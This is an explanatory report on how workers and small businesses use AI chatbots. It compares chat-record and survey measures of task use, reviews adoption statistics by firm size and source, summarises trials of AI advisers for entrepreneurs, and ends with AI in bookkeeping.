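| Designing software and computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

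Each of the first four columns of figures gives a task's share of AI use in one source. Editing makes up more than 15% of ChatGPT use, but O\*NET lists it for occupations that employ only 2.4% of workers. Far more people edit documents at work, but O\*NET usually treats editing as part of a larger task. For example, it counts a lawyer's editing of a contract as drafting legal documents.

The software that sorts chats usually has only the conversation, not the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help with data for a research project, the correct O\*NET task is "Research topics in area of expertise". The software might well assign the chat to analysing data to identify trends, which O\*NET doesn't list for that occupation. A few general tasks therefore collect chats from many kinds of job. The ten largest tasks account for 53% of use in ChatGPT's records, 46% in Claude's and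 61% in Copilot's, compared with 22% in the survey.

The survey shows each respondent ten tasks, so someone who uses AI mainly for editing can't say so if editing isn't one of them. Its figure of 0.1% for editing is therefore not evidence that people rarely edit with AI.

Chat records also give more weight to tasks that take many messages. In the researchers' model, the number of chats about a task is:

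how common the task is × its adoption rate × chats needed each time

Message counts give more weight to tasks that take more messages. Suppose two tasks are equally common and half of the people who do each one use AI for it. If the first takes nine messages and the second takes one, the first will make up 90% of their combined messages. This affects the ChatGPT data most, because they count single messages, while the Claude and Copilot data count whole conversations.

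The companies also used different models to do the sorting. Anthropic used Claude, Microsoft used GPT-4o and OpenAI used GPT-5 mini, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026). The Copilot conversations are from September 2024, while the ChatGPT data come from a February 2026 release. Each product also attracts different workers. Yin and Ogut point out in *Who Uses AI?* (2026) that the mix of users changes between releases too, so an apparent change in how people use a chatbot may come from new people joining.

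The low correlations make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it is, because a single very large category can greatly affect them. Editing alone accounts for half of the squared differences between the survey and ChatGPT's records. Ranking the tasks from most to least common raises the survey's correlations with the three sets of records to between 0.35 and 0.57. Grouping the tasks into 37 broader categories raises the original correlations to 0.54 for both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 for Copilot.

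Chat records are probably better for measuring basic activities such as writing, and the survey is better for linking AI use to particular jobs. When earlier rounds of the survey asked about basic activities, writing came first, as it does in ChatGPT's work messages. But several studies of AI's effect on employment use chat records to estimate each occupation's AI use, and Bick and colleagues think those estimates are likely to be inaccurate.

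Using ChatGPT's records, Chatterji and colleagues found that people in very different occupations use ChatGPT for much the same activities. "Getting information" and "making decisions and solving problems" are among the top five in nearly every occupation. General labels may also explain part of this similarity, since labels this broad would fit messages from almost any job.

OpenAI has since compared messages with their senders' occupations. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, found that 16.8% of work messages concern tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the sender's. The share is 43.5% when general tasks, such as editing, are excluded. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that about 39% of work messages concern tasks specific to particular occupations, and the rest concern general tasks.

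OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. Some people probably are taking on work they would previously have passed to a colleague, but the figures don't show how much of this work is new to them. For example, economics professors analysed data long before chatbots existed, but if the software labels their requests as data analysis, it could count them as doing someone else's job.

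## How many small businesses use them?

About a quarter of small American businesses with employees use AI. In the Census Bureau's survey of employer firms, 25.0% had used it in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied. These figures cover firms of all sizes, but they are close to the rates for small firms because most firms are small. The question covers AI of every kind, so the share using language models is probably a little lower.

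The table gives Willison's averages for the six surveys up to 4 October 2026, the last before the question's wording changed from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". Six surveys in a row cover the whole sample once.

| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

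Below 50 employees, size makes hardly any difference.

### Growth during 2026

The U.S. Census Bureau reviewed surveys from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, when the share of U.S. firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. By early May, 37% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and less than 20% of those with up to four.

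Small firms began to catch up over the summer. The national rate rose from 19.5% in early May to 24.6% in early October, and nearly all of the increase must have come from firms with fewer than 50 employees. Larger firms are only about 5% of all firms, so even a 10-point rise among them would have added just half a point to the national rate. The increase was also larger than businesses had expected, since their plans pointed to a rate of about 22% by the autumn, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

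Neither of two changes to the survey seems to explain the rise. The Bureau replaces its whole sample of businesses once a year, and it planned to stop using the old sample on 26 July 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). The rate was 21.5% in the last survey before that date and 21.8% in the next. The new name for AI also made little visible difference. The rate was 24.2% in the first survey that used it and 25.0% in the second.

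Between the first six surveys under the current definition and the six in the table, the average rate of use rose from around 30% to 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees, and from about 18% to 23% among all firms. Large firms gained about twice as many percentage points, which widened the gap, but both rates rose by roughly a third, so the ratio between them changed little.

### Why the smallest firms looked ahead

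Firms with one to four employees use AI slightly more than firms with five to 19, and the rate then rises among larger firms. Census economists call this pattern J-shaped. The dip is only about two percentage points, but each survey gets around 20,000 responses, so it is probably not due to chance.

Very small firms compared even better with larger ones under the old question, which asked about AI "in producing goods or services". In September 2025 the rates for all seven size classes were between about 7% and 13%, and Allen found little difference between firms with fewer than 50 employees and those with 100 to 249. *AI in Business*, a research summary from the US Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, concludes that small firms have recently closed the gap with large ones. That conclusion fits the old question's results much better than the new question's.

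When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, the rate for the largest firms rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% the following winter. The rate for all firms rose by only about 7 points. A likely reason is that large firms have departments for marketing, personnel and IT, and the old question left out most of what those departments do. In a two-person design studio, the person who sends the invoices also writes copy for clients, and if she used ChatGPT for the copy, she could already answer yes to the old question.

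Language models may also have weakened the older link between firm size and technology use. Dinlersoz's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* reports that AI use rose with firm size in Census data for 2017 and 2018, but that generative AI may change this. Using AI then often meant hiring specialists and preparing data, while using a chatbot requires only an account. In the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, the share of firms using language models was about the same in every size class except the largest.

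### New firms and old ones

The smallest firms include many new ones, which may be another reason for the dip. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger firms in their survey of executives in four countries. Someone who opened a business in 2025 could already choose chatbots when picking software and had no old routines to replace. Allen points out that nobody can separate the effects of age and size using the published Census figures.

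Payment records seem to show that newer firms adopt AI much faster than older ones. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses transactions from 4.6 million small firms with Chase business accounts between 2019 and 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter from its first payment for an AI service. Firms that first appeared in the data in 2019 took 77 months to reach 10% adoption. Those that first appeared in 2025 took six months, which the bank describes as almost 13 times faster.

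The comparison is misleading, because most of those 77 months came before ChatGPT existed. Counting from January of each group's first year gives the date on which it reached 10%:

| First year in the data | Months until 10% had paid for AI | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 77 | June 2025 |
| 2020 | 62 | March 2025 |
| 2021 | 51 | April 2025 |
| 2022 | 37 | February 2025 |
| 2023 | 23 | December 2024 |
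| 2024 | 15 | April 2025 |
| 2025 | 6 | July 2025 |

Firms open throughout the year, so the real dates are somewhat later, but this affects every group in much the same way. Old and new firms reached 10% at nearly the same time. There is still some evidence that a firm's age matters, since a firm open for six months was about as likely to have paid for AI as one open for six years, despite having had far less time to do so. People also tend to buy all kinds of software when they start a business.

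### Why a large firm is more likely to answer yes

A firm can answer yes to the Census question if only one of its employees uses AI, and a large firm has more employees who might. Suppose every worker in the country has the same chance, *p*, of using AI, regardless of what colleagues do. The chance that a firm with *n* workers has at least one user is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 5% of workers use AI, the chance that at least one worker at a firm uses it is 19% for a firm with four workers, 64% for one with 20, and almost 100% for one with 250. The largest firm therefore looks about five times as likely to use AI as the smallest, even though its workers are no more likely to use it.

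If the 45% of American workers who use generative AI for their jobs were spread randomly across firms, 91% of four-person firms would have at least one, yet only 23% of firms that size report any AI use. Workers at very small firms may use it less than others, users probably cluster in certain firms, such as consultancies, and some owners don't count occasional use.

Data from OpenAI's product for organisations are consistent with the formula. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public companies in the top quarter by revenue are 6.9 percentage points more likely than others to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. The difference remains among companies in the same industry. Among adopters, larger companies use it less per employee. All of these companies are fairly large, however, and the relationship could be different among small private ones.

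### The self-employed and others missing from the survey

The Census survey leaves out farms, businesses without employees, religious organisations and households that employ staff. It also misses the newest firms. The sample the Bureau used until July 2026 came from its 2023 register of businesses, so it could not include a café that opened in 2024. If new firms use AI more than others, this made the survey's rate of AI use slightly too low.

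The self-employed are a much larger gap in the data. JPMorganChase has the best figures on them, since many people who work alone have a business bank account. By December 2025, 15.3% of its business customers without employees had ever paid for an AI service, compared with 26.1% of those with employees. The combined rate was 17.7%, which implies that nearly four in five of these businesses have no employees.

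If the Census survey included the self-employed in that proportion, and they used AI 59% as often as employers (15.3 ÷ 26.1), the November 2026 rate would fall from 25% to about 17%:

(0.22 × 25) + (0.78 × 0.59 × 25) ≈ 17%

This is only a rough guide, because payments may understate how much the self-employed use AI. A freelance translator might use the free version of ChatGPT, or pay personally for a subscription they also use outside work. A firm with employees has more people who might need a subscription and more reason to pay for it through the business.

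JPMorganChase offers a different explanation, that people who work alone lack the time and skills to learn new tools. It points out that income doesn't explain the gap. Among businesses with annual revenue of $250,000 or less, 27.6% of employers had paid for AI, compared with 14.3% of the self-employed. Even among the self-employed with higher revenue, only 19% had paid for it. This is good evidence that subscription cost isn't the main obstacle, but it fits the explanation about free and personal accounts just as well.

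The self-employed seem to know less about AI than owners with employees. JPMorganChase cites a 2025 survey by the National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small firms, in which 48% of owners without employees were at least somewhat familiar with AI. The figure was 55% for owners with one to nine employees and 82% for those with 50 or more.

### What businesses pay for

JPMorganChase found that the median small firm paying for AI spent about $28 a month in 2025, roughly the price of one chatbot subscription. About 63% spent no more than $40 a month, and 72% paid for only one AI service. The median was close to $80 in 2022, when firms typically bought more specialised products, such as marketing software. The median fell because many new customers bought cheap subscriptions, while firms that had started earlier kept spending as much or more.

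Generative AI accounts for most of the growth. The share of the bank's small-business customers paying for it rose from less than 1% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Regular payers outnumbered occasional ones by about 1.7 to one in 2025, up from 1.2 to one in 2023, which suggests that many firms kept their subscriptions after trying them.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) estimated that 50.4% of US businesses paid for AI in March, far above the government's estimate of 18.9%, and complained that surveys are often unreliable. JPMorganChase also uses payment data, but it found that only 26.1% of employers had paid for AI by December 2025, when Ramp's figure was already above 46%. The bank's figure should be the higher of the two, because it counts any firm that has ever paid, while Ramp's counts only firms that paid in a given month. The bank probably misses some subscriptions that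 owners charge to other companies' cards, but this would have to be very common to explain the gap. It is more likely that businesses that choose Ramp's software are unusually keen on AI.

Among Ramp's customers, too, small businesses are behind medium-sized and large ones. Industry matters much more than size, according to the FRED Blog. By the end of 2025, 39.3% of JPMorganChase's small-business customers in the information industry and 30.3% of those in professional services had paid for AI, compared with less than 10% of those in construction.

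Businesses that pay for AI can also differ widely in how much they use it. TechInformed reports that in Ramp's summer data, the median customer that paid for AI spent $12 per employee a month, while the top 1% spent $7,401. At $12 per employee, a firm with ten staff could buy six $20 monthly subscriptions for them to share.

In Ramp's index, the share of businesses using AI was 56% in July 2026 and 55.9% in September, although a change in Ramp's method may affect the comparison. These figures don't support the claim in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share "is rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp gave that claim as its reason for turning its attention to spending per employee.

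### Polls of small-business owners

Polls by business groups and companies give the highest figures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published in October, reports that 66% of small businesses use AI. *Small Business Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that two-thirds of owners use AI, citing a November poll by Gusto, which sells payroll software. In March, Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) put the share at 76%, though only 14% had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

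| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data | Nonfarm firms with employees | Used AI in a business function in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25.0% |
| JPMorganChase | 4.6 million small firms with Chase accounts, including the self-employed | Has ever paid for AI | December 2025 | 17.7% |
| FRED Blog, from Ramp data | Ramp's business customers | Paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
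| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Small businesses | Uses AI | October 2026 | 66% |
| O'Bannon, on the Gusto poll | Small-business owners | Uses AI | November 2026 | About 67% |
| Goldman Sachs | Small businesses | Currently uses AI | March 2026 | 76% |

Firm size can't explain why the polls are so far above the Census figure, because the Census rate is only 40.7% even among businesses with 250 or more employees.

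The Census question covers only two weeks, which explains a little of the gap between its result and the Chamber's. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about 86% of workers who use generative AI for their jobs had done so in the previous week. If businesses followed the same pattern, limiting the Chamber's question to one week would lower its result from 66% to about 57%. Some owners may also have answered for themselves or their employees instead of the firm. But when the Census Bureau asked about workers' use of AI, the share was only five points higher than when it asked about the firm's.

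The main reason for the difference is probably who answers. The Census Bureau draws its sample from a register of nearly all employers, so the owner of a small repair shop with no interest in software is as likely to receive the survey as anyone else. A poll that recruits owners through a software company, a business network or an online panel will reach fewer people like that. The polls' sponsors also have an interest in the results. Gusto sells software, and the Chamber's findings include owners' worries about state AI laws and limits on their access to AI. For both reasons, these polls are weak evidence of how many small firms use AI.

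Still, the Census rate may be too low. Only about one in ten businesses answers the survey, and the Bureau can adjust for state, industry and size but not for interest in technology. Yotzov and colleagues, who do not sell software, found that 69% of firms use AI. The firms' executives seem to have counted fairly light use, since they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week themselves.

The polls are more useful for showing change, as long as the pollster keeps the same method. The Chamber's figure was 23% in 2023, 58% in 2025 and 66% in 2026. The latest increase, 8 points, is almost the same as the 7.7-point increase the Census Bureau measured over about a year.

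### Small firms in other countries

In the European Union, the share of businesses using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, with Denmark the highest at 42%, according to Eurostat figures cited in *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026). Eurostat's survey normally covers only businesses with ten or more employees, so the 20% leaves out the very small firms that make up most of the American total. It is fairer to compare it with the rates for US firms of ten or more employees. In the autumn of 2026, 22.1% of US firms with ten to 19 employees used AI, and every larger size class had a higher rate. American firms appear to be slightly ahead, but the European figure is about a year older, and a year of growth could remove the difference.

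Pulito and colleagues have better data on smaller firms in Denmark, from surveys of private businesses with at least five employees. Roughly half of the 1,907 firms that responded to Statistics Denmark in autumn 2024 used generative AI. That is above Eurostat's rate for Denmark a year later, even though the Danish survey includes smaller firms. Asking about generative AI by name may have reminded people to count chatbots. The responding firms were also larger on average, with 90 employees across the 2023 and 2024 surveys, compared with 36 for all firms with at least five. Adjusting for this would probably lower the share.

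Larger Danish firms, and those that already used a lot of digital technology, were more likely to use every kind of AI. Firms with many graduates in science and engineering were more likely to use older kinds, such as machine learning, while generative AI was more common in firms whose graduates had studied other subjects. A small law office or advertising agency, for example, employs such graduates and may need no technical staff to start using generative AI. Pulito and colleagues also cite research that found markedly higher adoption among large firms in 11 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

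Worldwide figures for small firms are much less reliable. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Growth Catalyst* (2025) cites a survey by the World Trade Organization and the International Chamber of Commerce in which 41% of small firms and more than 60% of large ones used AI. It also repeats a claim, which it credits to the web design company ColorWhistle, that 77% of small businesses worldwide use AI.

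## What do small businesses use them for, and does it help?

Small American businesses that use AI mostly use it for a few tasks, especially marketing and writing. The most detailed evidence comes from the AI supplement, a set of extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its business survey from November 2025 to February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, an analysis of the answers by Census economists, distinguishes between use by the firm as a whole, use in particular business functions and use by workers. The Bureau listed 15 functions, including finance, customer service, marketing and human resources.

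| Use | Share of firms with AI use at that level | Approximate share of all firms |
|---|---|---|
| Function: sales and marketing | 52% | 9% |
| Function: strategy and business development | 45% | 8% |
| Function: IT | 41% | 7% |
| Worker task: writing or editing | 85% | 20% |
| Worker task: searching for information or technical help | 50% | 12% |
| Worker task: analysing documents | 47% | 11% |

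Among firms whose workers use generative AI, 85% have workers who write or edit with it. This is not the share of workers who do so. The last column multiplies each figure by the share of all firms that use AI at that level, which is 18% for functions and 23% for worker tasks.

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few things. Of those that use it in a business function, 57% use it in three or fewer, and 65% of firms whose workers use it do so for three or fewer tasks. Firms are least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing. But three functions may be a lot for a very small business. A hair salon has no research department and hardly any distribution, so using ChatGPT for adverts, appointment reminders and price planning may cover most of its office work.

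The high figure for strategy is less surprising for firms this small. In a company with four employees, an owner who asks a chatbot whether to open on Sundays may count as using it for strategy.

### How far these figures describe small firms

The U.S. Census Bureau has released the supplement's results by firm size as data files (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The headline percentages in the table cover firms of all sizes, but they mostly describe small firms because each firm counts once. Willison's adoption rates and Allen's firm counts by size imply that about 93% of American firms using AI have fewer than 50 employees.

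This puts limits on how different small firms can be. If all the larger AI users used it for sales and marketing, the share among small ones would be:

(52 − 7) ÷ 0.93 ≈ 48%

If none of the larger firms did, it would be 56% (52 ÷ 0.93). The figure for firms with fewer than 50 employees must be between the two. The same method gives 41% to 48% for strategy.

Small firms may use AI more than large ones for some purposes. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap* (2025) lists automated marketing as one use in which firms with fewer than 250 employees were ahead. The office advocates for small businesses, and its comparison dates from when the Census question still left out much of what large firms do with AI.

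### What a very small firm does with a chatbot

Many owners seem to use one general chatbot for everything. In a survey by the web-hosting company Bluehost, 73% of small businesses used ChatGPT, while each kind of specialised AI tool, such as those for marketing, sales or accounting, was used by fewer than 12%. Owners copied ChatGPT's text into their websites, emails, product listings and proposals. Just over half used AI every day, and 47% were in their first year of using it. Bluehost sells websites and online tools to small firms, so its survey is better evidence of how owners use AI than of how many do.

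OpenAI (2025) describes similar uses from its Small Business Jam, a training event held at five sites, where it worked with owners on planning, marketing, visual design, customer outreach, websites and daily operations. Many of the owners had fewer than five employees, and some worked alone. OpenAI chose which uses to teach, so they may not be the ones owners would have found by themselves.

The questions owners asked in a Kenyan trial illustrate what planning with a chatbot involves. A restaurant owner asked whether to change the menu, and a milk seller asked which products to add. Others asked how to motivate employees, how to spend money on expanding a shop, how to raise healthy chickens and how to deal with bankruptcy.

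Chatbots do some of these jobs better than others. DevelopmentAid's *When small businesses ask AI for help, what do they actually get?* reports a test in which every chatbot wrote a good professional email for a Sri Lankan clothing exporter. But ChatGPT invented a salary figure that could have persuaded a restaurant owner not to hire someone the business could afford. When an Indian maker of chilli sauce asked about exporting to Europe, every chatbot explained the EU's labelling rules, but none mentioned the Indian food licence she needed before she could export. Owners can usually tell whether an email sounds right, but will find it much harder to notice that a clear and detailed answer has left out a licence.

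A firm can also use AI without making it part of how the business runs. The Cherie Blair Foundation's *Adopted, not embedded* (2026), a report on 3,072 women entrepreneurs around the world, defines adoption as any initial use, however shallow, and treats integration into the firm's routines as a separate step. Goldman Sachs' poll of American owners found that far more used AI than had fully integrated it into core operations.

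### When staff use AI but the firm does not

In the Census supplement, 23% of firms reported that their workers used AI, while 18% reported using it in a business function. At least 5% of firms must therefore have had workers using AI without using it in a business function. The AI vendor TinyFish, citing the Census data in its newsletter, puts this share at nearly 7%, which would be about three in ten of the firms whose workers use AI. About 2% of firms would then have AI in a business function but no workers using it, as an online shop might if software on its website answers customers automatically.

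TechInformed points out that the firm's respondent answered the questions about workers, so the 7% includes only firms where the respondent knew that workers used AI. Any use that the respondent doesn't know about comes on top of that. It can be sensible not to count known use by workers as use by the business. For example, a receptionist at a dental practice might use a free ChatGPT account to soften a reminder about an unpaid bill, even though the practice hasn't bought anything, trained anyone or changed how it works.

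It is hard to distinguish a worker's AI use from the firm's when the owner's own account is the firm's only AI tool. For example, a florist with one employee might use the same ChatGPT account to plan a holiday and write a Mother's Day advert. She is both worker and manager, so this isn't "shadow AI", which is use without the employer's approval. She also fills in the survey, so whether the shop counts as an AI user depends on whether she thinks of the account as hers or the shop's.

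Her drafts, instructions and any customer details she has pasted in are in a personal account, so an assistant who takes over the adverts, or someone who buys the shop, would have to start again.

### Agents

Software companies have begun to offer small firms tools that do more than write text for the owner to copy. In July 2026 OpenAI launched a training programme for small businesses built around ChatGPT Work, with connections to software from Shopify, Intuit, Wix, Dropbox and others (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT programme for small businesses*). Such connections would let an agent work directly in the programs where a shop keeps its orders, files and accounts.

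The launch is evidence of what OpenAI wants to sell, but it is weak evidence of how many small firms use agents. The supplement's headline results do not count agents separately. Bluehost's survey suggests that the typical small business had made little progress in using agents, because owners were still moving text between programs by hand.

A few startups have gone much further. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services startup that rebuilt the work of its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and debt collectors as a sequence of AI modules. Owners may hold back even when the technology is good enough. Colaiacovo and Koning's June 2026 study of 199 startup founders, as summarised by the blogger Buteau, suggests that founders' willingness to hand work over matters as much as what they believe AI can do.

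### Do firms that use more AI do better?

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that commercial performance is better at firms that use AI in more functions, use it for more worker tasks, or invest more in changing their operations around it.

The link does not show that AI improved any firm's results, because firms chose whether and how widely to use it. A business with rising sales has more money to spend on new tools, and a capable manager might both run the firm well and be quick to try new software.

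This could happen even if AI had no effect. Suppose that 50 firms are growing and 50 are not, and that 20 of the growing firms adopt AI but only 10 of the others do. Two-thirds of the AI users (20 of 30) are then growing, compared with 43% of the non-users (30 of 70). Economists can adjust for industry, size and other traits that the survey records, but the survey doesn't measure an owner's skill or energy. The same person also reports both the firm's use of AI and its performance, so an optimist may overstate both.

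Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau also cautions in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* (2026) that although AI users generally perform better, it is hard to tell from this survey or others whether AI is the cause.

### The Kenyan trial

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the tool. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers gave half of them free, unlimited use of an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. They gave the model a description of the kind of business it would be advising, so that it would suggest borrowing from family or joining a savings group instead of raising venture capital. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions.

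The other half received guides to running a small business. Owners rarely read such guides, and only one of the 640 mentioned them when describing changes to their business. The guides still made the comparison fairer, because owners in either group might report better results out of politeness after receiving something from researchers.

The researchers found the owners through Facebook adverts. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Monthly profits mostly ranged from about $15 to $340. Four in five had never used a generative AI tool, according to the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. Almost all the owners (97%) completed all four surveys over the two months after the adviser became available.

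On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue and profit. Otis and colleagues' main measure combined weekly and monthly figures for both. The estimated effect was 0.05 or −0.01 standard deviations (a unit for how much businesses differ from one another), depending on how strictly they limited the influence of extreme values. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.05 estimate ran from −0.06 to 0.16, so the data are consistent with a small benefit or a slight loss.

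The average combines better results for some owners with worse results for others. Among owners whose businesses were in the top half before the trial, those with the adviser did just over 15% better than those without it. In the bottom half, those with the adviser did about 8% worse. The researchers had said in advance that they would compare these groups, so they are less likely to have found the difference by trying many comparisons.

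The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, describes the gains more cautiously. It reports a loss of nearly 10% among weaker businesses and says that stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15%. The gap between the two groups is a little over 0.20 standard deviations, down from 0.27 in the 2024 version. The evidence that the adviser affected strong and weak businesses differently is better than the evidence for the size of either effect.

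The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Otis and colleagues found that weaker owners were especially likely to follow the generic ones, such as cutting prices and spending more on advertising. Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. One cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a popular new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

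This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an exploratory analysis of the chats and survey answers. Owners in the bottom half may also have had less money to carry out the better ideas, or may have been in markets where nothing worked very well. Two months is a short time to judge an advertising campaign. The model is now more than three years old, and a current one might give weaker owners better advice, particularly if it could see their accounts, but we can't tell from this trial.

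### Trials since then

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a later trial with 515 high-growth startups around the world. (Koning also worked on the Kenyan trial.) Every startup got access to leading AI models, money to use them and technical training. A randomly chosen group studied cases of firms that had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice.

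Compared with the other startups, the group that studied the cases:

- found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy
- completed 12% more tasks
- were 18% more likely to gain paying customers
- earned 1.9 times as much revenue
- wanted 39.5% less outside investment, but no fewer workers

Both groups in the trial had AI tools, so it tests the value of knowing where to use AI and can't show what would happen to a firm with no AI at all. The 1.9-fold difference in average revenue also may not reflect what a typical startup gained, because the largest gains were among the top 10%. If 100 new companies earned an average of $1,000 each, and two of them then earned an extra $45,000 each, the average would rise to $1,900 even though the other 98 had gained nothing. One startup in the trial went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme, so a few such successes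 could have a large effect on the average. A small shop with steady trade has much less room to grow like this.

As in Kenya, the firms that did best benefited most, whereas in many earlier experiments on narrow tasks such as writing, weaker workers gained the most. A shop owner can usually use a well-written email as it is, but has to choose between business ideas and make one work.

The evidence is better for specific jobs in online retail. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports randomised experiments with millions of users and products on a large international shopping platform. The seven uses tested in 2023 and 2024, including customer-service chatbots in several languages and better product descriptions, raised sales by 0% to 16.3%, according to AIgazine. Small shops do much the same work but may not see the same results. The platform built the tools into its own systems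 and could test which ones raised sales, while a shop with 40 orders a week would struggle to tell a 5% gain from chance.

*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), a smaller trial, compared business plans by 36 students who had practised with an AI tool called Vantage and 16 who had not. The students who used Vantage scored 67.6% on average and the others 60.5%. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and a higher mark for a plan may not lead to a more profitable business.

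Trials with more ordinary firms are still going on. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to divide 600 unregistered businesses into four equal groups, which will get an AI assistant, business-management software, both or neither. This will let the researchers separate the effect of AI from that of better software. Their final survey is due in 2027. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a trial in Chile of a short online course that uses AI prompts to teach marketing, stock control, record-keeping and financial planning. *AI Adoption* (Aristidou, 2025) describes a British trial of ways to get small and medium-sized firms to use AI, due to end on 31 December 2026.

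### Effects on staffing

Few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. The Census economists put the share at 2%, which appears to mean 2% of the firms that use AI. (If it meant 2% of all firms, it would be about one in nine AI users.) Most AI users (66%) say they use it only to help with existing tasks, so at most a third can have replaced any. Jarmin puts the share that have replaced tasks at about a quarter, and 71% of firms that replaced tasks did so for only a small number. Together these figures suggest that about 7% of AI users have replaced more than a few tasks:

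0.25 × 0.29 ≈ 7%

Firms had expected larger changes. In the Bureau's first AI supplement, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues found that about 27% of firms using AI had replaced tasks and 5% had seen employment rise or fall. Firms expected these shares to rise to nearly 35% and 12% in the near future. The 5% includes firms that added workers, so it isn't directly comparable with the newer 2%, but the share replacing tasks does not seem to have grown as expected.

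The 2% figure is not very informative about the smallest firms. A firm with three employees can't cut a job without losing a third of its staff, so it is more likely to put off hiring instead. An owner who writes adverts with ChatGPT rather than hiring a part-time marketing assistant would truthfully report no decrease in employment, even though the firm would otherwise have employed one more person.

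Firms that use AI in more functions, and those that invest more in reorganising their operations around it, are more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for those two factors, wider use by workers has no significant link with cuts. This fits the idea that using a chatbot to draft emails has little effect on jobs, while redesigning a whole process can eliminate some. But some firms may both adopt AI and lay people off because they are trying to cut costs.

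Danish records show that chatbots have had little effect on pay or working hours so far. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked surveys of chatbot use to official employment data. Workers reported that chatbots made them more productive, and most employers in the occupations most suited to AI had chatbot initiatives. But comparisons over time showed effects close to zero on earnings and recorded hours, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces. The data cover employers of all sizes and don't measure profit, so some small firms may still have gained.

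Startups are an exception. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that American startups whose work was more exposed to generative AI reduced employment within two quarters of ChatGPT's release, mainly in junior roles. These startups also became more productive and grew faster, and new companies made up for the lost jobs. The study compares startups by how much AI could help with their work, rather than by whether they used it. Venture funding was also shrinking in late 2022, and if that hurt software startups more than others, some of the early job losses may not have been caused by ChatGPT.

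## How are they used for bookkeeping, invoices and tax?

Language models seem well suited to bookkeeping, since much of it is reading and sorting short texts such as receipts and bank statement lines. But mistakes are hard to spot, because books with a payment in the wrong category look as tidy as correct ones.

### The work, step by step

Bookkeeping starts with recording each transaction. Accounting programs import payments from the bank, and the owner adds receipts and bills, often as photos. Older programs read these with optical character recognition, which turns an image into text. According to *AccountAgent* (2026), a description of an AI accounting system, these programs reduced typing but struggled with complex documents. A language model that accepts images can pick out the supplier, date, tax and total even if the layout is unfamiliar. Software built around a language model can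 also find the documents. Toot, a British bookkeeping product in private beta, fetches its customers' invoices from Gmail. A person still needs to check the figures against the originals. General chatbots may drop rows, swap digits or lose minus signs when they turn bank statements into spreadsheets, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025).

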